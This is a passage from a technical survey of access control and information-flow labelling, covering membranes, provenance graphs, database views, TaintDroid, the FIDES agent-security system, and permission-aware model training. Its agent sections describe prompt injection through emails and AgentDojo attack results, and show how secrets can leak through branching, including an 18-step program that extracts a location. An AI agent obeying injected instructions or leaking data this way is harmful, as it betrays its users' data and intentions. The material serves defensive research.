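These results support using membranes to control access to objects, if the implementation handles concurrency properly. They give much less assurance about secrecy. Murray assumed that any message might contain arbitrary data. Swasey and colleagues treat a plain number as always safe to share, so their theorem would still hold if Chloe learned every number in the report, as long as she couldn't change them in a way that broke the stated conditions.

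### References and information

After Ana turns off the switch, Chloe still has the words "Page 1" because the membrane passed them through as plain data. A comment in Miller's code calls such data "irrevocable knowledge". Wrapping the text would achieve little if Chloe's program could still read the characters, because it could copy them into a new object unconnected to the membrane.

The boundary between references and data can also fail when data works as a reference. TahoeLAFS is a file storage system in which each capability is a random string. Its designers said that users with read-only access to a directory would get only read-only access to its contents. Stefan and Mitchell showed that this can be broken. If Ana saves the string that grants write access to a directory in a file inside that directory, Ben, who has read-only access, can read the string and use it to change the directory.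 The system can't intercept the string because it looks like any other text. A membrane has the same weakness if an object behind it gives out a password that works elsewhere.

Label propagation, described earlier, follows information instead of references. The two approaches cover different events:

| Event | Membrane | Label propagation |
|---|---|---|
| Chloe gets the report through the folder | wraps the report | checks the report's label |
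| Chloe passes her access to Dev | allows it until Ana turns off the switch | refuses Dev if the label excludes him |
| Chloe's program copies a sentence into a new file | has no record of the file | gives the file the report's label |
| Ana withdraws Chloe's access | cuts off every wrapper at once | must find and correct the stored labels |
| Chloe retypes the sentence on another computer | has no record | has no record |

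Reference tracking avoids label creep because it ignores the contents of ordinary data. A program that has read the report can therefore still write a lunch rota that everyone can open, but it can also copy the takeover price into that rota.

An owner can reduce the loss by exposing less data. The report could have a method that checks whether it mentions a given department, but no method that returns its text. Chloe would learn one fact per question, and the wrapper could limit how many questions she asks. She would still keep every answer, and enough answers could reveal most of the report.

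### A model behind a wrapper

A developer that serves a trained model over the internet can treat it as an object with methods. Suppose the model can answer a prompt, produce a fine-tuned version that stays on the developer's machines, or export its weights. The table shows what a customer has left after the developer turns off access:

| Request made earlier | What it returned | With a plain forwarder | With a membrane |
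|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a prompt | text | customer keeps the text | customer keeps the text |
| Fine-tune the model | a reference to the new model | customer can still use the new model | wrapper refuses requests |
| Export the weights | numbers | customer keeps the numbers | customer keeps the numbers |

A membrane would help most with fine-tuned models. The service wraps the fine-tuned model before returning it to the customer, and does the same with any further model the customer makes from it through the service. The developer can then revoke access to the original and all these models with one switch, without having to search for them. If the service returned direct references instead, the fine-tuned versions would remain available after the developer closed access to the original.

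The weights are plain data, so the membrane would let them through. They stay with the developer only if no method that customers can call returns them, whole or in pieces that could be reassembled. A developer should keep customers from calling the export method and check that debugging and backup methods don't return the weights too.

The wrapper has to let answers out, because customers pay for them. It can only refuse some prompts, shorten replies or limit how many it sends.

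Running the service on seL4 would give the developer firmer control over access to the weights, but it still wouldn't track the answers. The program that runs the model would hold the capabilities for the memory containing the weights, and each customer would get only a badged message channel to that program. The developer could revoke one customer's channel without disturbing the others. But sending text through the channel creates no new capability, so the derivation tree would not include the answers or any model that the customer later trains on them.

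## Access decisions made by querying a derivation graph

seL4's tree records which permission came from which. A system can also record what people did to the data, and search that record whenever somebody asks for access. Park, Nguyen and Sandhu proposed this in 2012 under the name provenance-based access control. It suits rules about the past, such as "students may not review their own homework". A list of permitted reviewers can express that rule only if somebody updates the list after every submission.

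### Recording actions and versions

When a user completes an action, the system stores the user, the action, and the objects that the action read and produced. Three types of arrow connect them. "Used" leads from an action to an object it read, "generated by" leads from an object to the action that produced it, and "controlled by" leads from an action to the user who performed it. An arrow can also have a subtype, which shows whether a version came from grading or revision.

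Every change creates a new version with its own node in the graph, so the arrows always point back in time. *Provenance-Based Access Control Models* (Nguyen, 2014) also defines a reverse for each arrow, which means a query can follow the graph forward in time, for instance to check whether anyone has graded a homework since its author submitted it.

The smallest worked example comes from Nguyen, Park and Sandhu, in *Dependency Path Patterns as the Foundation of Access Control in Provenance-aware Systems*. On an online course, student s1 submits a homework, team member s2 revises it and professor p1 grades it:

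```
version 3  --generated by-->  grade       grade   --controlled by-->  p1
grade      --used-->          version 2
version 2  --generated by-->  revise      revise  --controlled by-->  s2
revise     --used-->          version 1
version 1  --generated by-->  submit      submit  --controlled by-->  s1
```

The course wants only the original submitter to see the graded version. Its policy therefore has to describe the route from a graded homework back to that student, however many revisions lie between them. A dependency path pattern describes such a route with a regular expression, a notation for sequences that may vary in length. The sequences here consist of arrow types:

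```
isAuthoredBy =   (generated by[grade] . used)?
               . (generated by[revise] . used)*
               . generated by[submit]
               . controlled by
```

A dot means "then". A question mark means the step occurs at most once, and a star means it occurs any number of times, including none.

When someone asks to read version 3, the system follows every route from that version that fits the pattern. It goes back through the grading to version 2, through the revision to version 1, and through the submission to s1. The result is the set {s1}, so the system allows a request from s1 and refuses one from s2. Further revisions would lengthen the route without changing the result.

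Refusing s2 may be undesirable, since s2 wrote part of the homework. If the pattern could end at a revision as well as a submission, the query would return both students. The professor is not in the set either and needs a separate rule. Nguyen and colleagues expect real systems to combine path patterns with other controls, such as roles for students and staff.

This method is more flexible than the join rule, but its safety depends on the policy. A policy can reproduce the join rule by checking every ancestor's reader list, but nothing prevents a policy author from writing a pattern that admits someone who may not read the sources.

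### From a pattern to a decision

The system handles a request in five steps:

1. It finds the policy for the requested action, such as reading or grading.
2. It takes each rule in the policy and looks up the named pattern that the rule uses.
3. It searches the graph for everything that the pattern reaches from the starting point.
4. It tests the result, for example by checking whether the user is in the set or counting its members.
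5. It combines the answers to all the rules and allows or refuses the request.

The rules can depend on the object's history as well as the user's. In Nguyen's larger version of the homework system, a student may review a homework only if its author has submitted it, nobody has graded it, and it has fewer than three reviews. The student also can't be its author or have already reviewed it.

*A Provenance-based Access Control Model for Dynamic Separation of Duties* (Nguyen, Park and Sandhu, 2013) adds details of each action to the derivation graph, such as the time, the user's role or a weight. In one of its policies, a teaching assistant may grade a homework only when the reviews of it have a total weight of at least 3. A fellow student's review counts as 1 and a designated grader's as 2. Each weight is stored with its review, so later changes to the weights need not affect existing reviews.

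When the record is incomplete, rules that require a past action fail safely by refusing access, but rules that require an action not to have happened can wrongly allow it. If the system failed to record s1's submission, the reading rule would refuse s1, who would probably complain. If it failed to record somebody's review, the reviewing rule could let the same person review the homework again, and it might go unnoticed.

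Some gaps are hard to avoid. Nguyen points out that if a user writes a document after reading two others, only the user can say whether it derives from either of them, and even the user may not remember every source. Software can compare the texts but can't settle the question. Users could declare the missing arrows themselves, but a student who could declare himself the submitter would gain access to the grade. The system would have to control who may declare what, and decide whether a declaration adds to the recorded history or overrides it.

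Timing can also cause errors. Suppose a piece of homework may have only two reviews and Alice has written one. Bob and Charlie both ask to write the second. If the system checks Charlie's request before it has recorded Bob's review, it will allow a third review. Murray found a similar gap in the revocable membrane. Waiting for Bob to finish would be safe but slow, so Nguyen proposes immediately recording the approval as a temporary entry, which the finished action later replaces. This works only if the system can't start checking Charlie's request between approving Bob's and recording the approval.

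A graph could also help with originator control by identifying whose permission is needed. A system could trace Ruth's memo back to the agencies that produced its three sources, then retrieve each agency's rules. Nguyen and colleagues suggest this use but leave the method for later work.

### How long the search takes

To measure performance, Nguyen and colleagues filled a prototype with invented homework records. It ran on a virtual machine with 4 gigabytes of memory and a 2.5-gigahertz quad-core processor, and kept the whole graph in memory. They tested deep searches, which follow one long chain, as when a student replaces a homework thousands of times, and wide searches, which follow many arrows from one object, as when a homework has thousands of reviews.

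Sun, Park and colleagues (2015), in *A Provenance-aware Access Control Framework with Typed Provenance*, used a similar machine to test 500 copies of one request arriving almost simultaneously.

| Test | 2,000 arrows searched | 12,000 arrows searched |
|---|---|---|
| One deep request | 0.017 seconds | 0.718 seconds |
| One wide request | 0.014 seconds | 0.069 seconds |
| 500 deep requests | 7 seconds | 80 seconds |
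| 500 wide requests | 7 seconds | 20 seconds |

With six times as many arrows, a single wide request took about five times as long and a single deep one about 42 times as long. Both papers attribute the slowdown to the query software, which makes repeated nested calls as it moves along a chain. Sun and colleagues caution that their results apply only when the graph fits in memory.

Nguyen and colleagues consider 12,000 arrows an extreme case because they expect real graphs to consist of many small, unconnected pieces. That is plausible for homework, but less so for an office where one search index derives from every document, or for a model trained on thousands of files.

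Results were less encouraging on working cloud software. Nguyen added provenance checks to OpenStack, an open-source system for running virtual machines, and averaged ten runs of each command. A command to Nova, the part that manages the machines, normally took 0.75 seconds. It took 0.84 to 1.06 seconds when the check searched 20 arrows, and 2.29 to 4.10 seconds when it searched 1,000. The times were shortest when the graph and the access checks were kept inside Nova, and longest when they ran as two separate services.

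The time for a command to Glance, which manages disk images, rose from 0.55 seconds to at most 0.85 with 1,000 arrows in the graph. The Nova command took longer because it triggered several access checks instead of one. Nguyen suggests storing the first check's answer for reuse and replacing long chains with single summary arrows. Both should help, but the system would have to discard a stored approval whenever a relevant part of the graph or the policy changed, or a user could keep access after losing the right to it. The OpenStack tests did not include the time needed to add new actions to the graph.

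### Protecting the record itself

A derivation graph can be more sensitive than the objects in it. A student may read the reviews of his homework, but the graph also shows who wrote them. Nguyen and colleagues therefore distinguish provenance-based access control, which uses the graph to protect data, from provenance access control, which protects the graph.

Most early security research on provenance, including *Securing Provenance* (Braun, Shinnar and Seltzer, 2008), concentrated on protecting the provenance record. *An Access Control Language for a General Provenance Model* (2009) presents a policy language for this purpose. The language supports fine-grained rules and personal preferences, and combines the decisions when several policies apply to one request.

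Controlling access to each point in the graph separately is often the wrong approach, because the sensitive fact may be the connection between two points. Nguyen and colleagues propose controlling which path patterns a user may query instead. In a course, for example, one rule could determine whether students may ask who revised their papers. If they may, a second rule can limit the answer, perhaps to some of the revisers or to their departments without their names.

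A system can use a derivation graph to control access to the graph itself. In an example from Sun and colleagues, a user may ask who owns a piece of homework only if the graph shows that the user has graded it. The system searches the graph first to decide whether to allow the question, then again to answer it. The user sees only the result of the second search.

Even a refusal can reveal part of the record. If a student meets every other condition for reviewing a homework and the system still refuses, the student can work out that the homework already has three reviews. Withholding the reason for a refusal doesn't always prevent this, because a user who knows the policy can sometimes infer the reason. Policy authors therefore need to consider what users can learn from each decision, as well as who gets access.

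### When a result has more than one derivation

A path pattern shows how an object came about, but not always which of its sources were necessary. Suppose a database contains three rows:

| Row | Content | Level |
|---|---|---|
| a | Route 7 calls at Harwich | Public |
| b | The ship will take Route 7 | Secret |
| c | The ship needs fuel at Harwich | Confidential |

A query returns the ports the ship will visit, counting a fuel request as enough evidence of a visit. It can get "Harwich" by combining rows a and b, or from row c alone, so the derivation is (a and b) or c. A graph with arrows from the result to all three rows would not distinguish "and" from "or".

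Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, showed how a database can preserve it. Each row starts with its own symbol. When a query combines rows, the database multiplies their symbols, and when separate derivations give the same result, it adds them. The Harwich result therefore has the expression

```
(a · b) + c
```

A semiring is a set of values with addition and multiplication that obey most of the familiar rules of arithmetic, though subtraction and division need not exist. In particular, x · (y + z) must equal x · y + x · z. Databases often rearrange a query to run it faster, and these rules ensure that the rearrangement doesn't change the value attached to the result.

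The symbols can stand for several things. If they are true for rows that still exist and false for deleted ones, the expression shows whether the result survives a deletion. If they are sets of permitted readers, multiplication becomes intersection and addition becomes union. For classification levels, Foster, Green and Tannen described a clearance version in 2008, in which multiplication takes the stricter level and addition the weaker:

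```
(a · b) + c  =  weaker of (stricter of (Public, Secret), Confidential)
             =  weaker of (Secret, Confidential)
             =  Confidential
```

A high-water mark over everything the query read would label the result Secret, because row b is Secret. The semiring gives a lower level because someone cleared only for Confidential material could run the same query on rows a and c and still get "Harwich". For queries that select, combine and merge rows, a result is readable at a given level exactly when the query would produce it from the rows readable at that level.

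A database can store the expression and fill in the levels later. If officials declassify row b, the result becomes Public, and if somebody deletes row c, it becomes Secret. Neither change requires the database to run the query again. A stored label of Confidential would not be enough to work out either result. But an expression can grow much longer than a label, since a result may have thousands of derivations.

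### When the weaker level is safe

The alternative derivation must produce the whole result on its own. If row b also gave the date of the visit and the query returned "Harwich, 3 June", row c could not produce that result, and the correct level would be Secret. Extra details shown with a result can also reveal Secret information. A note that two sources confirm the visit would reveal to a Confidential reader that there is more evidence than the fuel request, and the full expression would reveal that row b exists.

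The original semiring method doesn't cover queries whose results depend on missing rows. If a query lists ships with no secret orders, for example, a ship appears because a row is absent, and an absent row has no symbol to put in the expression. Fenton's program, described earlier, leaked a secret in a similar way, through an assignment that did not happen.

The weaker level is also hard to justify for text from a language model. If a model reads all three rows and writes "the ship will visit Harwich", the wording may reflect the secret row even though row c alone would support the claim. The cautious choice is to mark the sentence Secret. Alternatively, the system can rerun the model in a fresh session with only rows a and c and release the new answer as Confidential. This requires a second run but avoids guessing which rows influenced the first answer.

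### Views that lend their owner's rights

Databases also have a long-established way to let people read results without access to the sources. A view is a stored query that users can read like a table, which makes it a wrapper around the tables it uses. Suppose Ana may read a staff table that includes salaries, and she creates a directory without them:

```
create view directory as select name, office from staff;
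grant select on directory to chloe;
```

When Chloe reads the directory, the database can check access to the staff table in two ways. An owner's-rights view uses Ana's permission, so Chloe can see names and offices even though she isn't allowed to open the table itself. A caller's-rights view uses Chloe's permission, so the database refuses her. The widely used database systems PostgreSQL and MySQL use the owner's rights unless the view's creator chooses otherwise.

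With an owner's-rights view, Ana deliberately gives Chloe indirect access to two columns. In the terms used earlier, she has declassified those columns and kept the rest restricted. A caller's-rights view gives Chloe no additional access. It saves her from writing the query herself, and suits cases where each user should see only what the underlying permissions already allow.

Checking the view owner's rights instead of the reader's can expose data. PostgreSQL can restrict access to individual rows, for example so that managers see only their own teams. When someone queries an owner's-rights view, PostgreSQL applies the row rules for the view's owner. If an administrator who may see every row creates such a view for all managers, each manager can see every team. The company search service that ran with administrator rights had the same fault.

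A filter inside the view can also fail to hide rows. Suppose Ana's view leaves out staff on secret projects, and Chloe queries it using a function she wrote. The database might run her function before the filter to save time, and the function could print the rows that the filter would have removed. PostgreSQL lets Ana mark the view as a security barrier, which makes the filter run before any function that might leak its inputs.

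An ordinary view stores no results, so revoking a permission takes effect at the next query. If Ana withdraws Chloe's permission on the directory, Chloe can no longer query it. If Ana loses her own permission on the staff table, the directory stops working for everyone. A materialised view stores its results to save time. In PostgreSQL, Chloe can keep reading those stored rows after Ana loses access to the table, because the database checks only Chloe's permission on the copy.

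## Labels that follow data through phones, AI agents and trained models

The harder it is to trace how data is processed, the more inputs a system has to count as sources, and the stricter its labels become. A database runs each query itself, so it can record which rows went into the result. Other kinds of processing are harder to follow. A phone can update labels at every small instruction an app runs. A language model turns a page of mixed text into an answer without showing which parts it used. Training blends thousands of documents into one set of weights.

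### TaintDroid

Android's permission system lets a user decide whether an app may read her location, but not where the app may then send it. *TaintDroid* (Enck, Gilbert and colleagues, 2010) described a modified version of Android that labels private data and logs each time an app sends labelled data over the network, a method called taint tracking. It worked on unmodified apps because the researchers built the tracking into the interpreter, the part of Android that ran the apps' code.

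TaintDroid stores a 32-bit tag beside each variable, with one bit for each kind of private data, such as location or phone number. The interpreter updates the tags as it runs each instruction:

| Instruction | Tag on the result |
|---|---|
| Set a variable to a constant | empty |
| Copy a variable | the same tag |
| Add two variables | both tags combined |
| Look up an entry in a list | the list's tag combined with the tag of the position |

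The last rule is needed for conversion tables. An app might capitalize letters by looking each one up in a table. The table contains nothing private, but the letter it looks up may come from a private message.

Elsewhere on the phone the tracking is coarser. Each file has one tag, and so does each message between apps, so if a message contains one private item, everything an app reads from it carries that item's tag. TaintDroid doesn't monitor system libraries written in C or C++. For many of their functions, it gives the result the combined tags of all the inputs. It also blocks apps from loading their own C or C++ libraries, which affected about 5 per cent of popular free apps in 2010.

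The researchers used TaintDroid to test 30 popular apps that could access the internet and at least one of location, camera and microphone. It flagged 105 transmissions of private data. The researchers judged 37 of these clearly legitimate, such as sending a location to download a map. They considered the other 68, which came from 20 apps, potential misuse. Half of the 30 apps sent the user's location to advertising or analytics servers. Some sent it in a binary format that a search of the network traffic for readable coordinates would have missed.

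The longer journal version of *TaintDroid* (Enck, Gilbert and colleagues, 2014) added a second test from 2012. By then only 20 of the apps still existed, and two of those crashed because they needed their own libraries. Eight of the apps that had sent locations to advertising or analytics servers were still available, and the testers saw three of them do it again. The other five may have stopped, or the testers may not have triggered the behaviour.

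Enck and colleagues had to stop tagging the number that identifies a phone's subscriber. The number begins with codes for the country and network, which Android uses as settings when it sends other data. Because each message had only one tag, the number's tag spread to whole messages and then to much of the phone. Finer labels would have reduced this label creep. Enck and colleagues later built a version that tracks individual bytes in messages. In a test that only exchanged messages, it was 50 to 475 per cent slower than ordinary Android, compared with 35 to 230 per cent for the version with one tag per message.

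The overhead was much lower in ordinary use. The 2010 version slowed a test of pure computation by 14 per cent and used 4.4 per cent more memory. On a later Android release, the slowdown was 18 per cent, or 32 per cent with a compiler that made apps faster overall. Setting up a phone call took under 30 milliseconds longer, and taking a picture under 1 per cent longer.

### Leaks through branching

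TaintDroid follows data that an instruction copies or calculates, but not the choices a program makes because of the data. Fenton's two-line program, described earlier, leaked one secret bit in this way. The same trick can extract a whole location. In the program below, `latitude` has a location tag:

```
low = -90
high = 90
repeat 18 times:
    middle = (low + high) / 2
    if latitude > middle, set low to middle
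    otherwise, set high to middle
send low
```

Each round halves the range that contains the latitude. After 18 rounds the range is less than a thousandth of a degree wide, or about 80 metres on the ground. But `low` has an empty tag, because the program calculated it entirely from constants, so TaintDroid would let it leave the phone without logging it.

Denning's fix, described earlier, would catch this by analysing the program's code before it runs. Enck and colleagues warn that such an analysis has to tag data whenever in doubt, which leads to widespread overtagging and false alarms. They accepted this limitation because they wanted to monitor ordinary apps, whose developers had no reason to hide what they sent. A developer who knows about TaintDroid can easily avoid it.

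### One task in FIDES

An interpreter shows which variables each instruction uses, but a language model doesn't show which parts of its context affected its output. The output therefore has to take the join of every label in the context, which is all the text the model reads before answering, including the user's request, earlier messages and results from software tools.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system for controlling AI agents that applies this rule. Each label lists the permitted readers, as in the earlier examples, and also marks the data as trusted or untrusted. A single untrusted input makes the output untrusted. The trust marking guards against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page and the agent follows them.

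Before running a tool call from the model, ordinary program code checks the labels. One policy allows actions with consequences, such as a payment, only if no untrusted data influenced them. Another lets the agent send data only if every recipient is on the data's list of readers.

Suppose Ana asks her agent to check her three latest emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to her calendar. Anyone can email Ana, so the emails are untrusted. In a simple agent, once the model reads the emails, its whole context becomes untrusted, and the system stops the model from creating the calendar entry. This prevents an attacker from misusing the calendar, but the agent also can't do what Ana asked.

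FIDES keeps the emails out of the main model's context. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the context has, FIDES stores the data in a hidden variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to a tool without reading it, or ask a second model, which has no tools of its own, to read it:

| Step | What the main model reads | Label on its context |
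|---|---|---|
| Ana makes her request | the request | trusted |
| A tool fetches the emails | the name of variable 1 | trusted |
| The second model checks variable 1 for a meeting request | the name of variable 2 | trusted |
| The main model opens variable 2 | "yes" | untrusted, yes-or-no only |
| The second model extracts the date, time and participants | the name of variable 3 | untrusted, yes-or-no only |
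| The main model sends variable 3 to the calendar | a confirmation | untrusted, yes-or-no only |

In the third step, the software restricts the second model's output to "yes" or "no". FIDES records this restriction in the label, and a policy can then allow the calendar entry even though untrusted data influenced the decision. A one-word answer leaves an attacker little room to include instructions. The policy must also accept untrusted details in the entry itself, so the attacker could still put a false meeting in Ana's calendar. But the hidden text could not make the main model send her files to someone.

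A short answer limits how much one question can reveal, but the label doesn't record how many questions were asked. In FIDES, joining two yes-or-no labels gives another yes-or-no label. Eighteen such answers would therefore have the same label as one, although the latitude program needed only 18 comparisons to find a location. FIDES can be extended to check the full history of calls, so a policy could count the answers separately.

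Hidden variables also reduce label creep for secrets. Suppose Ana asks the agent to move the takeover report to another folder and then send Dev a message about lunch. If the model had read the report, the message would inherit the label {Ana, Ben} and could not go to Dev. If the report stays in a variable, the agent can send the message. It still could not send Dev a summary of the report, because the second model would have to read the report to write the summary, which would then inherit the report's label.

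### Security and lost usefulness

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 user tasks and 36 attacks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a simple agent and 21 against FIDES. With checks, the researchers counted no successful attacks against either. AgentDojo's automatic scoring still marked some as successes, but the researchers inspected those cases and decided that the policies had blocked them or rightly allowed them, or that the attacks had only altered some text.

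With checks, the simple agent was as secure as FIDES, so the case for FIDES depends on how much useful work it allows. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. The last row is the unweighted average of the four environments.

| Environment | Simple agent, no checks | Simple agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
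| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |
| Average | 84.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 |

FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the simple agent with the same checks, but 34 points fewer than the agent with no protection. It did worse in travel because the policies allowed many of those actions even in an untrusted context, and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With o1, a stronger model from late 2024, FIDES led the simple agent by 16 points, and its score in travel rose from 41 to 68 per cent. Newer models would probably narrow the gap with the unprotected agent further, but they can't close it, because some banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids.

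The perfect security score also depended on favourable labels. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, whereas a company labelling real mailboxes would have to label fields without knowing where attacks will come from. The test left out restricted outputs such as "yes" or "no". It hid data only when it was untrusted, not when it was secret, so it did not measure how well hidden variables reduce label creep for confidential documents.

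Like TaintDroid, FIDES doesn't track what branching reveals, so an agent can leak part of a secret by whether it sends an email at all. Preventing this would mean forbidding almost every publicly visible action after the agent had read a secret, which Costa and colleagues considered too restrictive. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) presents a formal language for describing agents with a stricter rule, under which the label on a decision carries over to the results of whatever the agent does because of it. The paper argues that FIDES's guarantee is weakest where data can turn into instructions, and that leaks through such decisions can be made efficient. This objection is serious because agents spend most of their time turning text into decisions.

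### Later work on agents

Labels can also disappear between sessions. If an agent saves a note on Monday and reads it on Thursday, a system that keeps labels only while the agent runs will treat the note as new. TaintDroid avoided this by storing a tag with each file. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach with NeuroTaint, a program that examines an agent's log after the agent has finished and builds a graph of where its data came from, including data saved in earlier sessions.

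For each sensitive action, NeuroTaint checks whether the action's contents include untrusted text, even if the agent has reworded it. If it finds none, it removes or alters the suspect source and checks whether the agent would still have taken the action. This can detect a source that influenced the agent's decision even though none of its text appears in the action.

Cai and colleagues wrote 400 test scenarios based on 20 agent frameworks. NeuroTaint scored 0.928 and FIDES 0.522 on F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a system's alerts that were correct with the share of real flows it found. But Cai and colleagues built the scenarios around the kinds of flow that NeuroTaint is designed to detect. The two systems also do different jobs, since NeuroTaint's audit can explain a leak afterwards, while FIDES can block the action before it happens. The audit adds about a quarter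 of a second per run.

The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes other systems that act while the agent is running. CaMeL separates the agent's plan from the outside data it handles, and Agent-Sentry checks whether untrusted sources influenced the details of a sensitive tool call. The separate model that approves releases in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, described earlier, receives every protected record the agent has read, so it may detect a paraphrase or a coded reference. It outputs only SAFE or BLOCKED, because an explanation could reveal what the records contain.

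That paper also claims that a language model enforces all of FIDES's policies, and that an attacker could therefore manipulate it. This doesn't fit Costa and colleagues' description, in which ordinary code checks every tool call. The criticism applies better to the new system's own checker, which has to judge meaning and can make mistakes.

Another way to limit label creep is to measure each input's influence instead of assuming it. In earlier work described by Costa and colleagues, Siddiqui and others look for a smaller set of messages that would produce a similar answer, then run the model again on only that set, so the new answer needs only that set's labels. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes soft labels, which would estimate how much information an output carries about each input. Soft labels could work for general influence, such as the tone of a document. They are riskier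 for a takeover price, which is only a few digits long but may be the most valuable information in a report.

### Models trained on restricted documents

An agent's context has a list of contents, and the next task can start with an empty context. Training doesn't keep documents separate in this way, because every document can affect every weight. Under the join rule, the model therefore takes the strictest combination of all the documents' labels. Suppose the company trains a model on the takeover report, which Ana and Ben may read, the budget, which Ben and Chloe may read, and a contract, which Ana and Chloe may read. No one may read all three, so under this rule no one may use the model.

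Training a separate model for every combination of permissions would solve this, but the number of models doubles with each new group of documents. Ten groups could need 1,024 models, and 20 could need more than a million. Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues (2023), in *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture*, proposed one shared model with a separate module, called an expert, for each group. They call a group of documents with the same access rules a security domain. The system works as follows:

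1. The developer trains a base model on public text.
2. For each domain, the developer trains an adapter on that domain's documents alone and leaves the base model unchanged.
3. When a user sends a prompt, the system rules out every adapter whose domain the user may not read.
4. It compares the start of the prompt with the remaining domains and picks the few closest matches.
5. It combines the outputs of the chosen adapters, or merges their weights, to produce the answer.

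The aim is a property called non-interference. Let D and D′ be two sets of training documents, a the set of domains that a user may read, and x a prompt:

```
if D and D′ are identical in every domain in a, then
output(trained on D, a, x) = output(trained on D′, a, x)   for every x
```

"Output" here means the probability of each possible answer. If Dev may read only the handbook, replacing the takeover report with a blank page before training must not change the probability of any answer he might get.

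The fourth step could easily break this rule. Many models with experts learn to choose between them from all the training data, so the choice itself could reveal something about a restricted document. Tiwari and colleagues instead compute a separate numerical summary of each domain, and compare the prompt only with summaries of domains the user may read. When they group similar domains to speed up the search, they recalculate each group's centre for every request, leaving out domains the user may not read.

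They tested the design with two small language models, GPT-2 and OPT, on posts from Reddit and code from GitHub, with simulated access rights. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Compared with a model trained only on public data, the modular one improved perplexity by 38 per cent on text and 44 to 62 per cent on code. It took at most 1.9 per cent longer to respond if the experts ran in parallel. The results are good evidence that restricted data is worth using, but better prediction by small models doesn't show how much more useful a large model's answers would be.

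The answers still need labels if people save them. Suppose Ben may read the report and the budget, Chloe may read only the budget, and the system answers Ben's question with the budget adapter alone. Strictly, Chloe should not read the answer, because it depends on both documents. The system compared the prompt with both documents' domains before choosing that adapter. Ben could avoid the problem by sending the prompt with access to the budget only.

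Modules also make data easier to remove, because the developer can delete one adapter without retraining the rest. This would help if a court or regulator ordered the developer to delete a model trained on unlawfully held data. The main drawback is that the number of adapters grows with the number of domains. If every employee had a private domain, the company would need an adapter for each employee, which Tiwari and colleagues consider too expensive for millions of users.

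### Newer permission-aware models

Later designs differ in whether they keep restricted knowledge in separate modules. *Permit* (2026) cites several, including AdapterSwap (2024), which uses adapters to support both access control and data removal. According to *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025), *Permissioned LLMs* (2025) fine-tunes models on data divided by domain. *Permit* itself changes the model's internal representations (the numbers it calculates while producing an answer) based on the user's permissions.

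*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that dividing a model's weights by permission is impractical, because knowledge is spread across the whole network and entangled with general abilities. This is a strong objection to splitting a model that has already learned from mixed documents, but a much weaker one to the approach of Tiwari and colleagues, who train each adapter separately and so have no mixed knowledge to separate.

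Changing a shared model's internal calculations is more flexible than keeping an adapter for each domain, and it may work well in practice. But the restricted documents have already shaped the shared weights, so there is no obvious way to prove that nothing from them reaches an unauthorised user. Training a model to refuse has the same weakness. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* warns that models may seem to respect access limits and then fail on real data or detailed rules. It tests models on database queries with formal staff roles, comparing simple prompting, a separate checking step and fine-tuning. Such tests can measure how often a model breaks the rules, but they can't justify a weaker label the way non-interference can.

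A company can avoid much of this by keeping restricted documents out of training. The system can instead search them when a user asks a question, using that user's permissions, and put the results in the model's context. Ordinary access control then works, and revoking access takes effect at the next search. Tiwari and colleagues agree that this suits specific questions, but expect training to work better for learning a writing style or combining knowledge from many documents.

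### Differential privacy

Differential privacy offers a different reason to weaken a model's label. It limits how much any single training record can affect the result, without giving different users different access. Let M be a training method that includes some randomness, and let D and D′ be two sets of records that differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

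```
Pr[M(D) ∈ S]  ≤  e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]  +  δ
```

If the privacy parameters ε and δ are both close to 0, training is almost as likely to produce any given model with the record as without it. Developers commonly achieve this by capping how far each example can move the weights in a training step, then adding random noise to the step.

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Dev's medical record was in the training data. With δ at 0, studying the model can raise the outsider's confidence to e^ε / (1 + e^ε) at most:

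| ε | Largest ratio between the two probabilities | Highest possible confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73.1% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |

These are upper limits, and a real attacker may learn far less. A small ε gives the company a good reason to declassify a model trained on thousands of staff records, because the strict label was there to protect each person's record and the model reveals almost nothing that depends on any single record. The guarantee also covers anything made from the model without using the records again, including quantised copies and distilled students. Someone still has to decide what ε is acceptable, and training again on the same records adds to the total ε.

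The guarantee is much weaker for a secret that appears in many records. If the takeover price is in 100 memos, the limit for all of them together is 100 times ε. A strict setting of 0.1 for one memo becomes 10 for the whole set, which permits a ratio of about 22,000. Protecting a whole domain this way would take a lot of noise, since the domains in the text data used by Tiwari and colleagues contained between 3,000 and 900,000 samples each. Tiwari and colleagues cite studies in which GPT-2 lost between 1 and 40 per cent of its accuracy at an ε of 8, even when the guarantee covered only single examples.

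Differential privacy also doesn't help Ana use what she is allowed to read. It hides the report's details from her as thoroughly as from Dev, whereas Tiwari and colleagues' modules would let her use those details and give Dev nothing. It protects only the training records, so it doesn't cover text that someone puts in a prompt after training. A developer may also have restricted a model's weights because they were expensive to produce or because the model could be dangerous if misused, and a small ε is no reason to relax that restriction.

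## What counts as a derived model in standards, licences and law

A company that wants to restrict a model and everything derived from it has to decide which other models count as derived. A copy of the weights clearly counts, but a new model trained on the original's answers is a harder case, and standards, licences and laws differ on whether it counts. Depending on which text applies, the new model's developer may have to rename it, limit its use, apply for an export licence, delete it or do nothing.

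### Cisco's Model Provenance Constitution
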